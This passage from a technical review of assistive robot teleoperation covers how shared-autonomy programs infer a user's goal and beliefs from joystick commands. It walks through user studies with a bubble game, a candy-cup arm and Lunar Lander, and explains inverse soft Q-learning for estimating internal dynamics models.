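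The version with resistance and pull did better using the same inference, so the running total alone doesn't explain why changing goals is hard. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that users need to feel what the robot has inferred. If so, changing goals is hard partly because users don't know how far the estimate still has to move.

All these rules treat old evidence uniformly, although some of it can still be useful after the goal changes. Someone who has chopped vegetables for a salad and then decides on a stew still needs the vegetables. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) built a cooking robot that tracks sets of past actions and infers a change of goal when none of the sets fits any goal. It then looks for earlier actions that still fit with the newest one, discarding first those that serve the fewest recipes. The robot found the new goal faster than a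 recursive Bayesian method. This approach would be hard to transfer to a joystick, because a noisily rational model gives every push some probability under every goal, so no push rules a goal out.

### What the user can make the arm do

Even if the estimate changes easily, the user has only indirect control. Aronson and Short next ask which motions a user can make the program produce if it picks the action with the best expected value and the user's command affects only the estimate.

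In the earlier example, the arm is midway between the cups and some way short of them. Moving left scores 3 for cup A and 0 for cup B, moving right scores 0 and 3, moving forward scores 2 for both, and moving back scores −1 for both. When the cups are equally likely, the program moves forward, because the expected score is 2 for forward and 1.5 for left or right. It moves right once the probability of B passes two thirds. It never moves back, because forward scores higher for both cups and so has the higher expected score whatever the probabilities. A user who wants a clearer view therefore can't back the hand away with any sequence of commands.

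The actions that remain possible all lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of actions for which no alternative is better for one goal without being worse for another, but some actions on the frontier are also unavailable. For example, if moving forward scored 1.4 for each cup, it would be on the frontier, but the program would never choose it because at least one of left and right would always score 1.5 or more.

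For a point moving in free space, Aronson and Short go further. They score a motion by how well it points towards each goal, Q_g(x, a) = (g − x) · a, where g is now the goal's position. The best action then always heads for a single point:

x* = Σ_g b(g) · g

The arm's set point, the position it moves to and holds, is the average of the goal positions weighted by their probabilities. If cup A is 10 centimetres left of centre, cup B is 10 centimetres right, and B has a probability of 0.7, the set point is 0.7 · 10 + 0.3 · (−10) = 4 centimetres right of centre. The arm stops there, although there is nothing to pick up.

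A weighted average of this kind always lies in the convex hull of the goals, which is the smallest region that contains the goals and the straight line between any two of its points. For three cups on a table, the hull is the triangle with a cup at each corner, and for two it is the line between them. If the arm starts outside the hull, the program pulls it in whatever the user does. Once the arm is inside, the user can move it to any point, but only by giving input that produces the right probabilities. Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control, except that the driver can't see the setting.

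The setting also responds unevenly. At even odds, a command that changes the log-odds by 0.2 moves the set point by a centimetre. At log-odds of 8, the same command moves it by 0.015 millimetres. When the user in the 40-command example turns back towards A, the first 20 opposite commands move the set point by less than 4 millimetres, the next ten by 2 centimetres, and the last ten by 7.6 centimetres. The user would push for some time with almost no visible effect, and then the arm would swing across.

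Forgetting shortens the wait but makes it harder to hold the arm still. With the running total, a user who has brought the set point to 4 centimetres can let go and it stays there, provided the program counts a pause as neutral. With k = 0.9, the set point slides back to about 1.5 centimetres within ten updates. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (2024), Aronson and Short saw users find such resting places by feel and make use of them.

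They suggest that this indirect control may explain why people dislike assistance that leaves out their own command and remain dissatisfied with help that makes them faster. This is plausible, but the analysis is purely theoretical. The hull result assumes a single point, no obstacles, and a value function much simpler than the one used for Javdani and colleagues' robot arm.

Blending in the user's raw command also loosens the limits. If the user and the program both command full speed, the user can hold the arm still when the program's command has a weight of 0.5, and can drive the arm out of the hull at any lower weight. At the weight of 0.1 that Fu and colleagues use, the limits hardly matter.

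They return when the program takes more control as it grows more confident. Genua and colleagues' program chooses a position by weighing squared distances to the position the user has commanded and to each of the goals. Leaving aside obstacles and speed limits, the best position is

h · (commanded position) + (1 − h) · x*

where h is the normalised entropy of the estimate, which is 1 when all goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The arm therefore aims for a mixture of the place the user asked for and Aronson and Short's set point. With the six goals in their experiment, h is about 0.27 when one goal has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the rest equally. At 0.99 it is about 0.04, so moving the commanded position by a centimetre moves the target by less than half a millimetre. The twenty participants still rated their control at 5.65 out of 7, but none of them had to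 turn the arm around once the program was sure.

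## How users respond to help, and what the robot concludes

If people steer the assistance program as well as the arm, they should give different commands when the help changes, even if their goal stays the same. Aronson and Short tested this in two user studies, published in March 2024. The help was useful in one study and pulled the robot towards the wrong places in the other.

### A game with three levels of help

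Twenty-four participants used the arrow keys to drive a spiked ball into bubbles that drifted around a computer screen. The ball could cross the window in about two thirds of a second, which made it hard to control by hand. Each participant played three one-minute games, in varying order:

- **Direct control:** the ball followed the keys alone.
- **Assistance:** the ball followed an equal blend of the keys and the program's command.
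- **Guided autonomy:** the program moved the ball by itself, and the keys affected only its goal estimate.

The program inferred the player's target with the usual user model, which assumes that the help does not affect the player's input. Players popped significantly more bubbles with each increase in help. They also spent less time pressing keys under guided autonomy than in the other two games, but the equal blend did not significantly reduce that time compared with direct control.

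After each game, Aronson and Short asked the players what strategies they had used. They sorted the answers into seven themes, and one answer could fit several.

| Theme in the player's answer | Direct control | Assistance | Guided autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific tactic, such as moving along diagonals | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Active control | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Aiming at clusters of bubbles | 7 | 11 | 0 |
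| Steering in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Following the robot | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Random control | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Minimal input | 0 | 2 | 8 |

With the equal blend, many players steered roughly and left the fine movement to the program. One player "stopped caring about accuracy". Under guided autonomy, several tried their old strategy, found it no longer worked, and ended up holding down one key or pressing keys at random.

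The recorded key presses fit these accounts. Aronson and Short added up how far each player's input direction turned during a game, and the totals differed significantly between every pair of conditions. That measure alone doesn't refute the assistance-independent user model, because the model allows commands to depend on position, and help changes where the ball goes. A player whose ball overshoots less often has fewer reasons to reverse, even if they ignore the help. A better test would compare commands given from the same position, with the same target, with and without help. But the model is a poor explanation for players who hold one key wherever the ball is, and the players said they had changed strategy because the ball behaved differently.

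Random pressing was also a sensible strategy in this game. When the estimate was spread evenly over several bubbles, their pulls partly cancelled and the ball could hover between them. Almost any key press would shift the estimate towards one bubble, and it didn't matter which, because each was worth ten points.

### Help aimed at the wrong places

For the second study, Aronson and Short set up a robot arm in a public walkway and invited passers-by to use it to pick up one of two cups filled with candy. The arm started above the cups with its gripper pointing down. Participants moved it horizontally with a joystick, then pressed a button to lower it. They could still adjust its horizontal position on the way down. The gripper closed at a fixed height. If it caught a cup, the robot poured out the candy for the participant to keep.

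The program's candidate goals were three arbitrary points that formed a triangle around the cups. Neither cup was a candidate, so the "assistance" drew the arm away from what the participant wanted. The assistance had a blending weight of 0.5 in the first four trials. Aronson and Short kept the data of thirty participants, who succeeded in 42 of these 120 trials (35 per cent). Twenty-three of the participants succeeded at least once.

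The difficulty of the next four trials depended on each person's score:

- The 16 participants with no success or one success got an easier version, with the program's weight cut to 0.2 and the arm at half speed. They succeeded in 61 of 64 trials.
- The nine with two successes kept the same settings and succeeded in 16 of 36.
- The five with three or four successes got a harder version, with a weight of 0.8 and a faster arm. They succeeded in 10 of 20.

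Someone who steers as if there were no help moves the gripper over a cup, lets go of the joystick and presses the button. Without help the gripper would come straight down on the cup, but here the arm slides towards a false goal on the way down and the gripper closes on nothing. A participant who succeeds must have compensated, either by pushing against the pull or by first bringing the arm to a place where the pulls balance. In the harder version, pushing could not overcome a full-speed pull, because the program's command had four times the weight of the participant's. Those five people must also have influenced the goal estimate, whether or not they realised it.

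However, users can compensate without understanding the help. Someone could push back towards the cup each time they saw the arm slip, whatever the cause, and the assistance-independent model allows for such commands. The participants' own accounts are better evidence that some of them planned for the pull. Several described finding a position where the arm would stay put before starting the descent. One placed it so well that "I didn't need to touch the analog stick" even when the arm shifted on the way down.

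Participants also improved with practice. Aronson and Short compared the first two trials at each setting with the last two. Thirteen people had one more success in the later trials, thirteen had the same number and four had one fewer, an average gain of 0.3 successes (t(29) = 2.34, p < 0.03). The improvement suggests that people were learning to control the arm, but not necessarily learning about the help. Participants had no practice period, and the study had no unassisted condition, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the joystick and gripper.

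### Letting the robot do most of the work

Javdani and colleagues had already seen a user adapt to useful help in their 2015 grasping study. They plotted the commands of one participant who preferred expected-value assistance, and found that this person had changed strategy to exploit it, letting the robot do most of the task and giving only enough input to direct it to the right object. Along one axis the participant gave no input in any of the three assisted trials, because the assistance was already moving the robot towards all the objects in that direction.

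This divided the work efficiently, and the missing commands did little harm because the program didn't need to estimate a goal along that axis.

### Lost evidence and misleading evidence

A program that ignores these reactions can go wrong in two ways. As before, v is the amount a command adds to the log-odds under the program's user model. Let v* be the same quantity calculated from how people actually behave with the help they are getting.

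The program loses evidence when v is close to zero but v* is not. The command, or the lack of one, contains information about the goal, but the estimate doesn't change. The estimate then stays uncertain for longer, and the program's help comes later or is less specific.

Evidence is misleading when v favours a goal that v* does not. The user then has to provide opposing evidence to undo the error. The strategies people reported in the two studies differ in which of these errors they cause.

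When the user responds with **near-silence**, the robot mostly loses evidence, because a likelihood that treats inaction as neutral gives no weight to a satisfied user letting go. If the likelihood instead favours whatever object the arm is near, silence can mislead the robot, as when the arm waited beside cup A.

*Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that giving no input can mean agreement. The study compared people's behaviour with and without a display of the robot's goal probabilities. Twenty-five people watched an animated arm begin to move and chose whether to correct it or let it continue, and ten others drove a real arm with a gamepad. Both groups gave significantly less input with the display, although the real arm used the same inference program in both conditions. Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that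 people who can see the robot's estimate are more likely to let it act when the estimate is right and to intervene when it is wrong. The meaning of a lack of input therefore depends partly on what the user knows about the estimate.

The same problem can grow as people use the robot more. Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, built a robot that learns to help from repeated use. They warn that people who trust it to recognise their task may stop using the joystick altogether, which their method does not account for.

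Partial silence can mislead even when every push is deliberate. Suppose the help is already moving the hand forward, so the user corrects it only sideways. Object B is 45 degrees to the right of straight ahead and object C is 70 degrees to the right. The user wants B and pushes directly right, at 90 degrees. Suppose also that the program scores a push by how well it points at each goal, with a likelihood proportional to exp(cos θ), where θ is the angle between the push and the direction of the goal. The push is 45 degrees away from B but only 20 degrees away from C, so it multiplies the odds in favour of C by

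exp(cos 20° − cos 45°) ≈ exp(0.94 − 0.71) ≈ 1.26

If the directions stay roughly the same, ten such pushes shift the odds from even to about 10 to 1 in favour of the wrong object. Without help, the same user would have pushed diagonally, straight at B, and each push would have favoured B.

**Random key presses** carry no information about the goal, so v* is zero, but the program still counts each one as evidence. Suppose each press raises or lowers the log-odds by 0.2 with equal chance. The presses cancel on average, but a single run can still drift far from zero. After 100 independent presses, the log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.2 · √100 = 2, and log-odds of 2 correspond to a probability of 0.88 for a goal the user never chose. Holding down one arbitrary key is worse because all the false evidence points the same way. Aronson and Admoni's bound on expected loss doesn't apply here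 because it assumes a noisily rational user.

**Aiming at a cluster** is closer to what the program assumes. A push towards the middle of a group raises the probability of every bubble in it, and expected-value assistance then moves towards the group. In the game, when a bubble disappeared, the program divided its probability among the remaining bubbles in proportion to their existing probabilities, so the rest of the cluster received most of it. The player wanted the whole group, but the program models them as wanting a single bubble that they haven't yet revealed.

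Players who steered only in a general direction can cause a related error. They aim less carefully because the program will correct them, so a value of β that fit their play when they were alone is now too high. The program then treats a rough push as precise and may choose whichever bubble is closest to the line of that push.

**Exploratory movements** mislead the robot. One participant in the cup study began by moving the arm around "to try to understand how it responded to input". A push to the left to test the joystick looks the same as a push toward the left-hand cup. If the user then pushes equally far to the right, the two may roughly cancel, but if they stop exploring after the first push, the running total of evidence still favors the left-hand cup, whichever cup they want. People are most likely to explore at the start, when the robot has little other evidence to outweigh these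 movements. The error also makes it harder for the user to learn how the arm responds, because the robot's help changes with each test.

**Holding the robot at a stable point** can cause either error. A participant who finds a place where the pulls balance and then lets go gives no further evidence, so the estimate may stay spread across several goals even though the arm is where they want it. If they have to keep pushing to hold the arm still, the program counts every moment of the push as evidence for the goals in that direction. In the cup study, no estimate could have been right because the cups were not among the goals. Participants could succeed only by getting a wrong estimate to put the arm in a useful position.

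**Steering against the help** is the hardest strategy to interpret. A push away from the wrong object is good evidence of intent, but people also resist help towards the right one. Javdani and colleagues plotted the commands of a participant who preferred blending and sometimes pushed against the expected-value assistance. They calculated that the participant would sometimes have been pushing against the assistance even if the program had been given the true goal. The participant disagreed with the program about how to reach the object, yet the program would treat some of those commands as evidence for a different object.

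Measures of conflict between user and robot are ambiguous in the same way. Chen and colleagues calculate disagreement as one minus the average cosine similarity between the user's commands and the robot's, which is zero when they always point the same way and grows as they diverge. A high score can come from a wrong goal, a route the user doesn't want, or a user who overcorrects. Complaints from users are not much more specific. When Fu and colleagues asked participants to explain their preferences, some said that SAPS, one of the older methods in the comparison, "often resisted their inputs". That could describe a program that had the wrong goal or one that had the right goal but applied too much force.

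### How much the reactions matter

Aronson and Short did not measure how these reactions affected the accuracy of the goal estimates, which would have been difficult with their tasks. In the bubble game, any bubble was worth popping, and players who pressed keys at random had no particular target to compare with the estimate. In the cup study, the true goal was never an option. The effects on inference described above follow from the likelihood formulas, so we know which errors are possible, but not how common or large they are.

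The studies also involved simple tasks and mostly young, technically minded people. Students made up 21 of the 24 participants in the game and 26 of the 30 in the cup study. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes in the game and 10 in the cup study, where some people had watched others use the robot before their turn. Aronson and Short acknowledge that more complex help may be harder to adapt to because people would have more trouble understanding it.

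A designer could also reply that assistance works well enough with the wrong user model. In the 2015 study, the participant who pushed against expected-value assistance still finished faster with it than with blending. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an assistance program in simulation with an artificial user that reuses commands from less than five minutes of recorded human control. This assumes that people act much the same with help as without it, which they list as a limitation. Sixteen people then used the program on a real robot arm to thread nuts, mesh gears and insert pegs. It improved success rates in all three tasks, by up to 30 per cent in nut threading.

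That program corrects the user's movements without estimating a goal, so misreading the user's reaction can't lead it to infer the wrong one. Its success is therefore better evidence for low-level correction than for goal inference. Sha and colleagues' simulations also suggest that a mismatched user model can make the program less effective. In nut threading, the program scored 0.81 out of 1 with the artificial user it had trained with and 0.21 with a different one, which was still better than the second user's 0.03 alone. In peg insertion, though, a near-expert artificial user did slightly worse with the program (0.93) than without it (0.99).

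Aronson and Short argue that some of the gains usually credited to assistance come from users who adapt to exploit it, like the players who stopped aiming carefully and the participant who steered along only some of the axes. If so, a program that forced people to behave as they do without help would lose part of its benefit. The bubble game can't measure how large that part is, because its scores combine the effects of the help and the new strategies.

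Studies of repeated use are consistent with this idea but don't isolate it either. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), participants using a semi-autonomous robotic hand cut their average time from 306 seconds in the first trial to 235 in the third, with most of the improvement coming by the second. The paper attributes the improvement to people learning to coordinate with the hand, but practice at the task could also have contributed.

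*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) tested a mobile robot at home, closer to the conditions in which people would rely on such help. Users controlled the robot through electrical signals from their muscles, both with shared autonomy and unassisted. They became much faster with practice even without assistance, and for tasks close to the user, unassisted control sometimes matched shared autonomy. But shared autonomy helped more as users learned to use it, especially when they had to drive the robot between rooms and line it up with distant objects. By the final day, tasks took less time with shared autonomy, and the workload was comparable.

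## Inferring what the user believes the robot will do

Users who get faster with practice are partly learning how the robot responds to a command. Until they have learned this, a program can misread their intent even if it gives no help. Suppose a user believes that an arm moves 1 centimetre for each unit of joystick input, but it moves 0.5. To reach a target 4 centimetres away, they command 4 units, and the arm moves 2 centimetres. A program that interprets the command using the real gain (the distance moved per unit of input) infers that the target was 2 centimetres away.

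The command was right for the arm the user had in mind. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) bases a method of inferring intent on this idea. It assumes that people choose commands well according to their internal dynamics model, which is what they believe the robot will do in response to each command. An observer who knew that this user believed the gain was 1 would correctly read the target as 4.

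When used with the real dynamics, the noisily rational model treats the user's mistakes as random, so they should largely cancel over many commands. But a false belief about the dynamics produces the same mistake every time, and more commands only increase the program's confidence in the wrong target. Reddy and colleagues cite a classic study of one such error, in which people judging the motion of projectiles tended to ignore or underestimate inertia.

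The approach comes partly from research on brain-machine interfaces, which convert neural activity into cursor movement. Golub, Chase and Yu (2013), in *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, used a monkey's recorded neural commands and the known targets to estimate how the monkey expected the cursor to move. The estimated model explained the commands significantly better than the real dynamics did. In a study of two monkeys, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, found that the mismatch between the internal model and the real interface explained roughly 65 per cent of the cursor's movement errors. These monkeys hit nearly every target, usually in under a second, so even a skilled user can have a mistaken model.

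The 2015 study suggests that a user's internal model may be hard to infer from joystick commands. The internal models explained the monkeys' errors only when Golub and colleagues fitted them to the activity of tens of neurons. Models fitted to the cursor's velocity alone did no better than the real mapping, and a joystick supplies about as little data as that velocity. But a user who misjudges the gain or neglects inertia should leave a pattern in the joystick commands themselves, whereas the pattern in the monkeys' errors lay mostly in combinations of neurons.

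### Fitting beliefs to commands

To learn the real dynamics, a program can record each situation, command and outcome, and fit a model that predicts the outcome. This doesn't work for the internal dynamics model, because the recording contains what happened and not what the user expected. Reddy and colleagues infer the expected outcome from the user's choice of command, in training tasks whose goals the program knows. Their algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, assumes a noisily rational user with β = 1, so in each task i the likelihood p_i(u | x) is proportional to exp(Q_i(x, u)). Two further equations tie Q_i to the user's beliefs:

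Q_i(x, u) = Σ_x' T̂(x' | x, u) · [ R_i(x, u, x') + γ V_i(x') ]

V_i(x) = log Σ_u exp(Q_i(x, u))

In the first, the soft Bellman equation, T̂(x' | x, u) is the internal dynamics model, the probability the user assigns to reaching situation x' from situation x after command u. R_i is the known reward for the task, and γ discounts later rewards. A command's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the user expects it to lead.

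The second equation gives that value, V_i. It is "soft" because it slightly exceeds the value of the best command when other commands are nearly as good. For example, V_i is 5.02 when two commands are worth 5 and 1, and 5.69 when both are worth 5.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists use closely related equations to infer preferences from choices people make over time, such as when to trade in a car. There, as in most work on robots, the unknown is the reward. Reddy and colleagues instead fix the reward and solve for the user's beliefs.

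The soft Bellman equation lets the program infer a user's beliefs from their commands. Suppose the program has asked a user to reach cup A, on the left, and the user keeps pushing right. To make those pushes likely, the program has to give "right" a higher Q than "left". Under the Bellman equation, it can raise the Q of "right" only by changing T̂ so that, in the user's mind, pushing right moves the arm towards A. Without this constraint, the program could raise the Q directly and learn nothing about what the user believes.

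Solving the equations exactly for every candidate T̂ would be slow, so the algorithm adjusts Q and T̂ together to minimise

Σ_i Σ_recorded (x, u) −log p_i(u | x) + (ρ/2) · Σ_i Σ_all (x, u) δ_i(x, u)²

The first part is small when the model makes the recorded commands likely. δ_i is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation, so the second part penalises values of Q that don't follow from the supposed beliefs. The constant ρ sets the weight of this penalty. When positions are continuous, the program can't check every situation, so it checks a sample gathered by playing at random. The method also assumes that the user expects one definite outcome from each command.

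### Separating beliefs from goals

The method needs known goals because the same commands can fit several combinations of goal and belief. In the two-cup example, suppose some users wrongly believe the joystick is reversed. A push to the right could then come from a user who wants B and understands the joystick, or from one who wants A and thinks it is reversed. If the program assigns the two beliefs equal probability, its probability for B stays at 0.5 however often the user pushes right.

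It helps to assume that most users understand the controls correctly. If the program gives a 0.9 probability to the user having them right, three pushes to the right raise the probability of B to 0.84, compared with 0.93 if it ignores the possibility that the user has them reversed. But further pushes to the right can't raise it above 0.9, since they don't distinguish the two explanations.

A task with a known goal can help the program tell whether the user has the joystick backwards. If the program asks the user to reach A, which is on the left, and they push right three times, the probability that they have it backwards rises from 0.1 to 0.59. Two more pushes to the right raise it to 0.88.

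One known task isn't enough to infer beliefs richer than "normal or reversed", because the program could explain every command by assuming that the user expected it to lead straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore collect commands on several tasks that share one internal model, since the user can't believe that the same button, pressed in the same place, leads to two different targets.

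Their other remedy is a prior that keeps the internal model near the real dynamics:

T̂(x' | x, u) = Σ_w f(w | x, u) · T(x' | x, w)

Here T is the real dynamics and w is any available command. The function f gives the probability that a user who commands u expects the real effect of w. In the opening example, the user commands 4 and expects the real effect of 8. The restriction assumes that users expect only effects that some available command really has. That makes learning easier, but it can exclude what the user actually believes. For example, if the joystick only went up to 5, no available command would have the effect this user expected.

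*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) uses a related prior on how accurate the person's model is, and estimates the reward and the beliefs together. The learned policies performed robustly under a prior that the expert's model was highly accurate. This is useful for copying experts, but it doesn't show that the method recovers the beliefs of someone who is badly mistaken.

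More data alone would not remove this difficulty. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and false beliefs. They prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, a person who always picks up cup B may want B and steer well, or may want to avoid B and steer as badly as possible.

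A preference for simple explanations doesn't determine which reward and planner produced a person's behaviour. Reversing both leaves the behaviour the same and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Some of the shortest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Watching the person do more tasks may not help either, because a planner that reverses every reward fits them all. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about what people want or how they plan, which observation alone can't supply.

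Reddy and colleagues also assume that people in the training tasks pursue the goals they were given and plan nearly optimally according to their beliefs. In practice, this means a calibration session, in which a user of an assistive arm might reach for marked objects before the program tries to infer any unknown goal. The algorithm can in principle run without known goals, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the beliefs too hard to learn.

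Another way to get more information is to change the robot's dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on results showing that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve ambiguity about the reward, and studies how to choose the dynamics so that few demonstrations are needed. It varies the dynamics to learn one reward, much as other methods vary the task to learn one set of beliefs. This suits an expert who understands each version of the robot. If a program changed the gain to learn an ordinary user's goal, it would also have to infer whether the user had noticed the change.

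Even a nearly correct model of the user's beliefs may be too inaccurate for inferring their intent. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that if the dynamics an observer assumes differ at all from those the person plans with, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be close to the true one, and in the worst case can be nearly unrelated to it.

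A tiny error can matter a lot. Suppose a user thinks a gripper works half the time, but the observer's model uses 51 per cent. A reward of +1,000 for success and −1,000 for failure is worth nothing on average to the user, so it doesn't affect what they do. The observer calculates its value as 0.51 · 1,000 − 0.49 · 1,000 = 20, and expects the user to strongly prefer using the gripper.

This result covers every reward function, including strange ones like that. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, and a robot choosing between two cups has very few to consider. If the cups are on opposite sides, mistaking a gain of 1 for 0.5 doesn't change the direction of each push. If one cup is 2 centimetres away and the other is 4 centimetres away in the same direction, the same mistake makes the robot pick the wrong cup.

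### Giving users the motion they expected

Once the program has an internal dynamics model, it can help without inferring a goal at all. Reddy and colleagues define the user's intent as the situation they want next. When the user gives command u, the program predicts what they expect to happen, then executes the command w whose real effect is most similar:

w* = the w that minimises D_KL( T̂(x' | x, u) ‖ T(x' | x, w) )

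D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same. When the user commands 4 and expects the arm to move 4 centimetres, the program executes 8, and the arm moves as expected. This is called internal-to-real dynamics transfer.

Because the program keeps no goal estimate, it can't accumulate false evidence for a cup, and it doesn't pull the arm towards an object the user hasn't chosen. But it also helps less, since it only corrects what each command does and the user still has to steer all the way. The program also needs an accurate model of the real dynamics.

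A model of the user's beliefs, T̂, can also improve goal inference. The program learns T̂ on known tasks, then uses it in place of the real dynamics when it infers the reward in a new task.

### Simulated users and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues first tested the algorithm on simulated users whose false beliefs they had chosen. On a 7-by-7 grid, one user confused the four direction buttons in the same way everywhere, while another confused them differently in different squares. The algorithm estimated the user's beliefs more accurately as the number of training tasks grew. The prior favoring beliefs near the real dynamics could help when the confusion was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when it varied between squares.

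In a continuous task, the simulated user had to move a point with inertia to a target, but acted as if the point had no inertia and the buttons set its speed directly. Without help, the user swung back and forth around the target or went out of bounds. The algorithm correctly inferred this false belief, and with help the user tended to go straight to the target.

Another experiment on the grid tested reward inference. A standard method that assumed the user knew the real dynamics failed to learn the right rewards. It succeeded when it instead used the user's beliefs, which the algorithm had learned on known tasks. A third method, which tried to learn the rewards and beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest.

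These tests show that the algorithm can find a false belief when that belief causes the errors. The user study examined whether people's errors have that cause. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine landing sites served as the training tasks. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each participant played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in varying order.

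The program could run the game's physics but had no formula for them, so Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random settings of seven parameters, such as engine power and game speed, and looked for the mixture of settings that best explained the players' commands. Game speed mattered far more than the other parameters. The commands fitted a game slower than the real one, which would also have weaker forces. Participants played as if they underestimated gravity, and they often crashed.

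With help, participants landed successfully far more often and crashed far less (p < 0.0001 for both). They also rated a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 (not significant) |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
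| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

Although the program often replaced the button a player had pressed, players felt that it carried out their intended actions better than the unassisted game did. In the grasping study by Javdani and colleagues, by contrast, participants felt less in control with the more helpful method. Giving people the motion they expect may feel less like interference than moving towards a goal on their behalf. The game was still hard with help, and participants on average disagreed with the statement that they hadn't crashed.

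It is less clear whether the help worked because it had identified a false belief. Assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, and a slower craft is easier to land whatever the player believes. Someone who understands gravity perfectly but reacts too late would also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less thought.

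One way to tell such causes apart is to model several of them at once. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* does this for people tracking a target with a cursor. It estimates how uncertain their perception is, how variable their movements are, how much they mind effort and how their internal model differs from the truth. The Lunar Lander model, by contrast, attributes every systematic error to beliefs.

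The study also reveals little about differences between users. For people who played the assisted rounds first, Reddy and colleagues trained the program on earlier participants' unassisted play. They later checked that each person's own unassisted play led to the same internal model, and it did. Either the participants shared an error or the model was too coarse to separate them. In both cases, the program corrected everyone's input in much the same way, so a version that simply slowed the craft would have been a useful comparison.

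### When the help changes the user's beliefs

The method learns from unassisted play and assumes that the user's beliefs stay fixed. Reddy and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for someone who has practised with a robot but still finds it hard to control. But the help changes how the robot responds, so the user is now practising with a robot that behaves differently from the one they used during training.

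In the opening example, let g be the real gain and ĝ the program's estimate of the gain the user believes the arm has. The program multiplies each command by ĝ/g, so the arm moves ĝ for each unit of input. The user therefore experiences the estimated gain, whatever it is. In the table, the real gain is 0.5 and the user always wants to move 4 centimetres.

| Situation | User believes the gain is | Program thinks the user believes | Command | Arm moves |
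|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1 | – | 4 | 2 cm |
| Help, correct estimate | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 cm |
| Help, estimate too high | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 cm |
| The same help, after the user adapts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 cm |
| Help switched off | 2 | – | 2 | 1 cm |

When the program correctly estimates what the user believes, the arm does what the user expects, so they have no reason to change that belief. If the estimate is wrong, the arm overshoots at first, but a user who learns from this comes to hold the estimated belief. If the program then refits its model to the new commands, it gets a gain of 2, and the original estimate appears to have been right all along. An estimate of the user's goal can confirm itself in a similar way, but here the arm ends up going where the user wants.

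When the help stops, the user's error is worse than it was at the start, because they have practised with an arm four times as responsive as the real one. Even help based on a correct estimate keeps the user's original false belief in place. That may be fine for an arm that always provides this help, but not for training someone to use the arm without help.

This follows from the formula, but the Lunar Lander study didn't measure it. Some participants in that study played with help before they played without it, and their unassisted play still fitted a slower game. Their beliefs may have been stable, as the method assumes, or 45 rounds with a craft that behaved as if the game were slower may have reinforced them.

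The players performed 18 actions a minute without help and 84 with it. Reddy and colleagues count this as an advantage because switching quickly between thrusters keeps the craft stable. But the program had learned its model from a style of play that the players largely gave up once it began to help. As in the bubble game, this change in behaviour alone doesn't prove that the players' beliefs changed, since the help also altered where the craft was and how fast it moved.

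Research on other tasks suggests that beliefs may not stay fixed. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), people thought aloud while playing games whose rules they had to discover. Across 144 recordings, they settled on a false belief about the rules 15 times and later corrected it in 11 of those cases. Mistaken expectations about motion may last longer, because the strength of gravity is harder to notice and put into words than the rules of a puzzle. The players also made 136 slips, pressing something other than what they intended. A method that attributes repeated errors to beliefs could mistake a habitual slip for a misunderstanding.

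Exploration is another complication. *Human motor learning dynamics in high-dimensional tasks* models people learning to move a cursor with their finger joints. Like the users in Lunar Lander, its learners choose movements they expect to have the effect they want, but they also add exploratory noise. A program that fits one fixed set of beliefs to such a person would average over several stages of learning.

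When the robot also helps the user towards a goal, an internal model learned from unassisted play leaves out the help the user expects. Suppose cup B is 4 centimetres to the right and the user thinks the help will carry the arm 6 centimetres that way. To reach B, the user will push 2 centimetres to the left, and a program using that model could still infer the wrong goal from the push.

In principle, the program could learn what users believe about the help by recording their commands on known tasks while the help is on. The internal model would then be large, because it would need to cover how the arm moves at different goal estimates, which the user can't see. Reddy and colleagues fitted internal models with at most seven parameters to continuous tasks, and they expect larger models to need better ways of ruling out false solutions.

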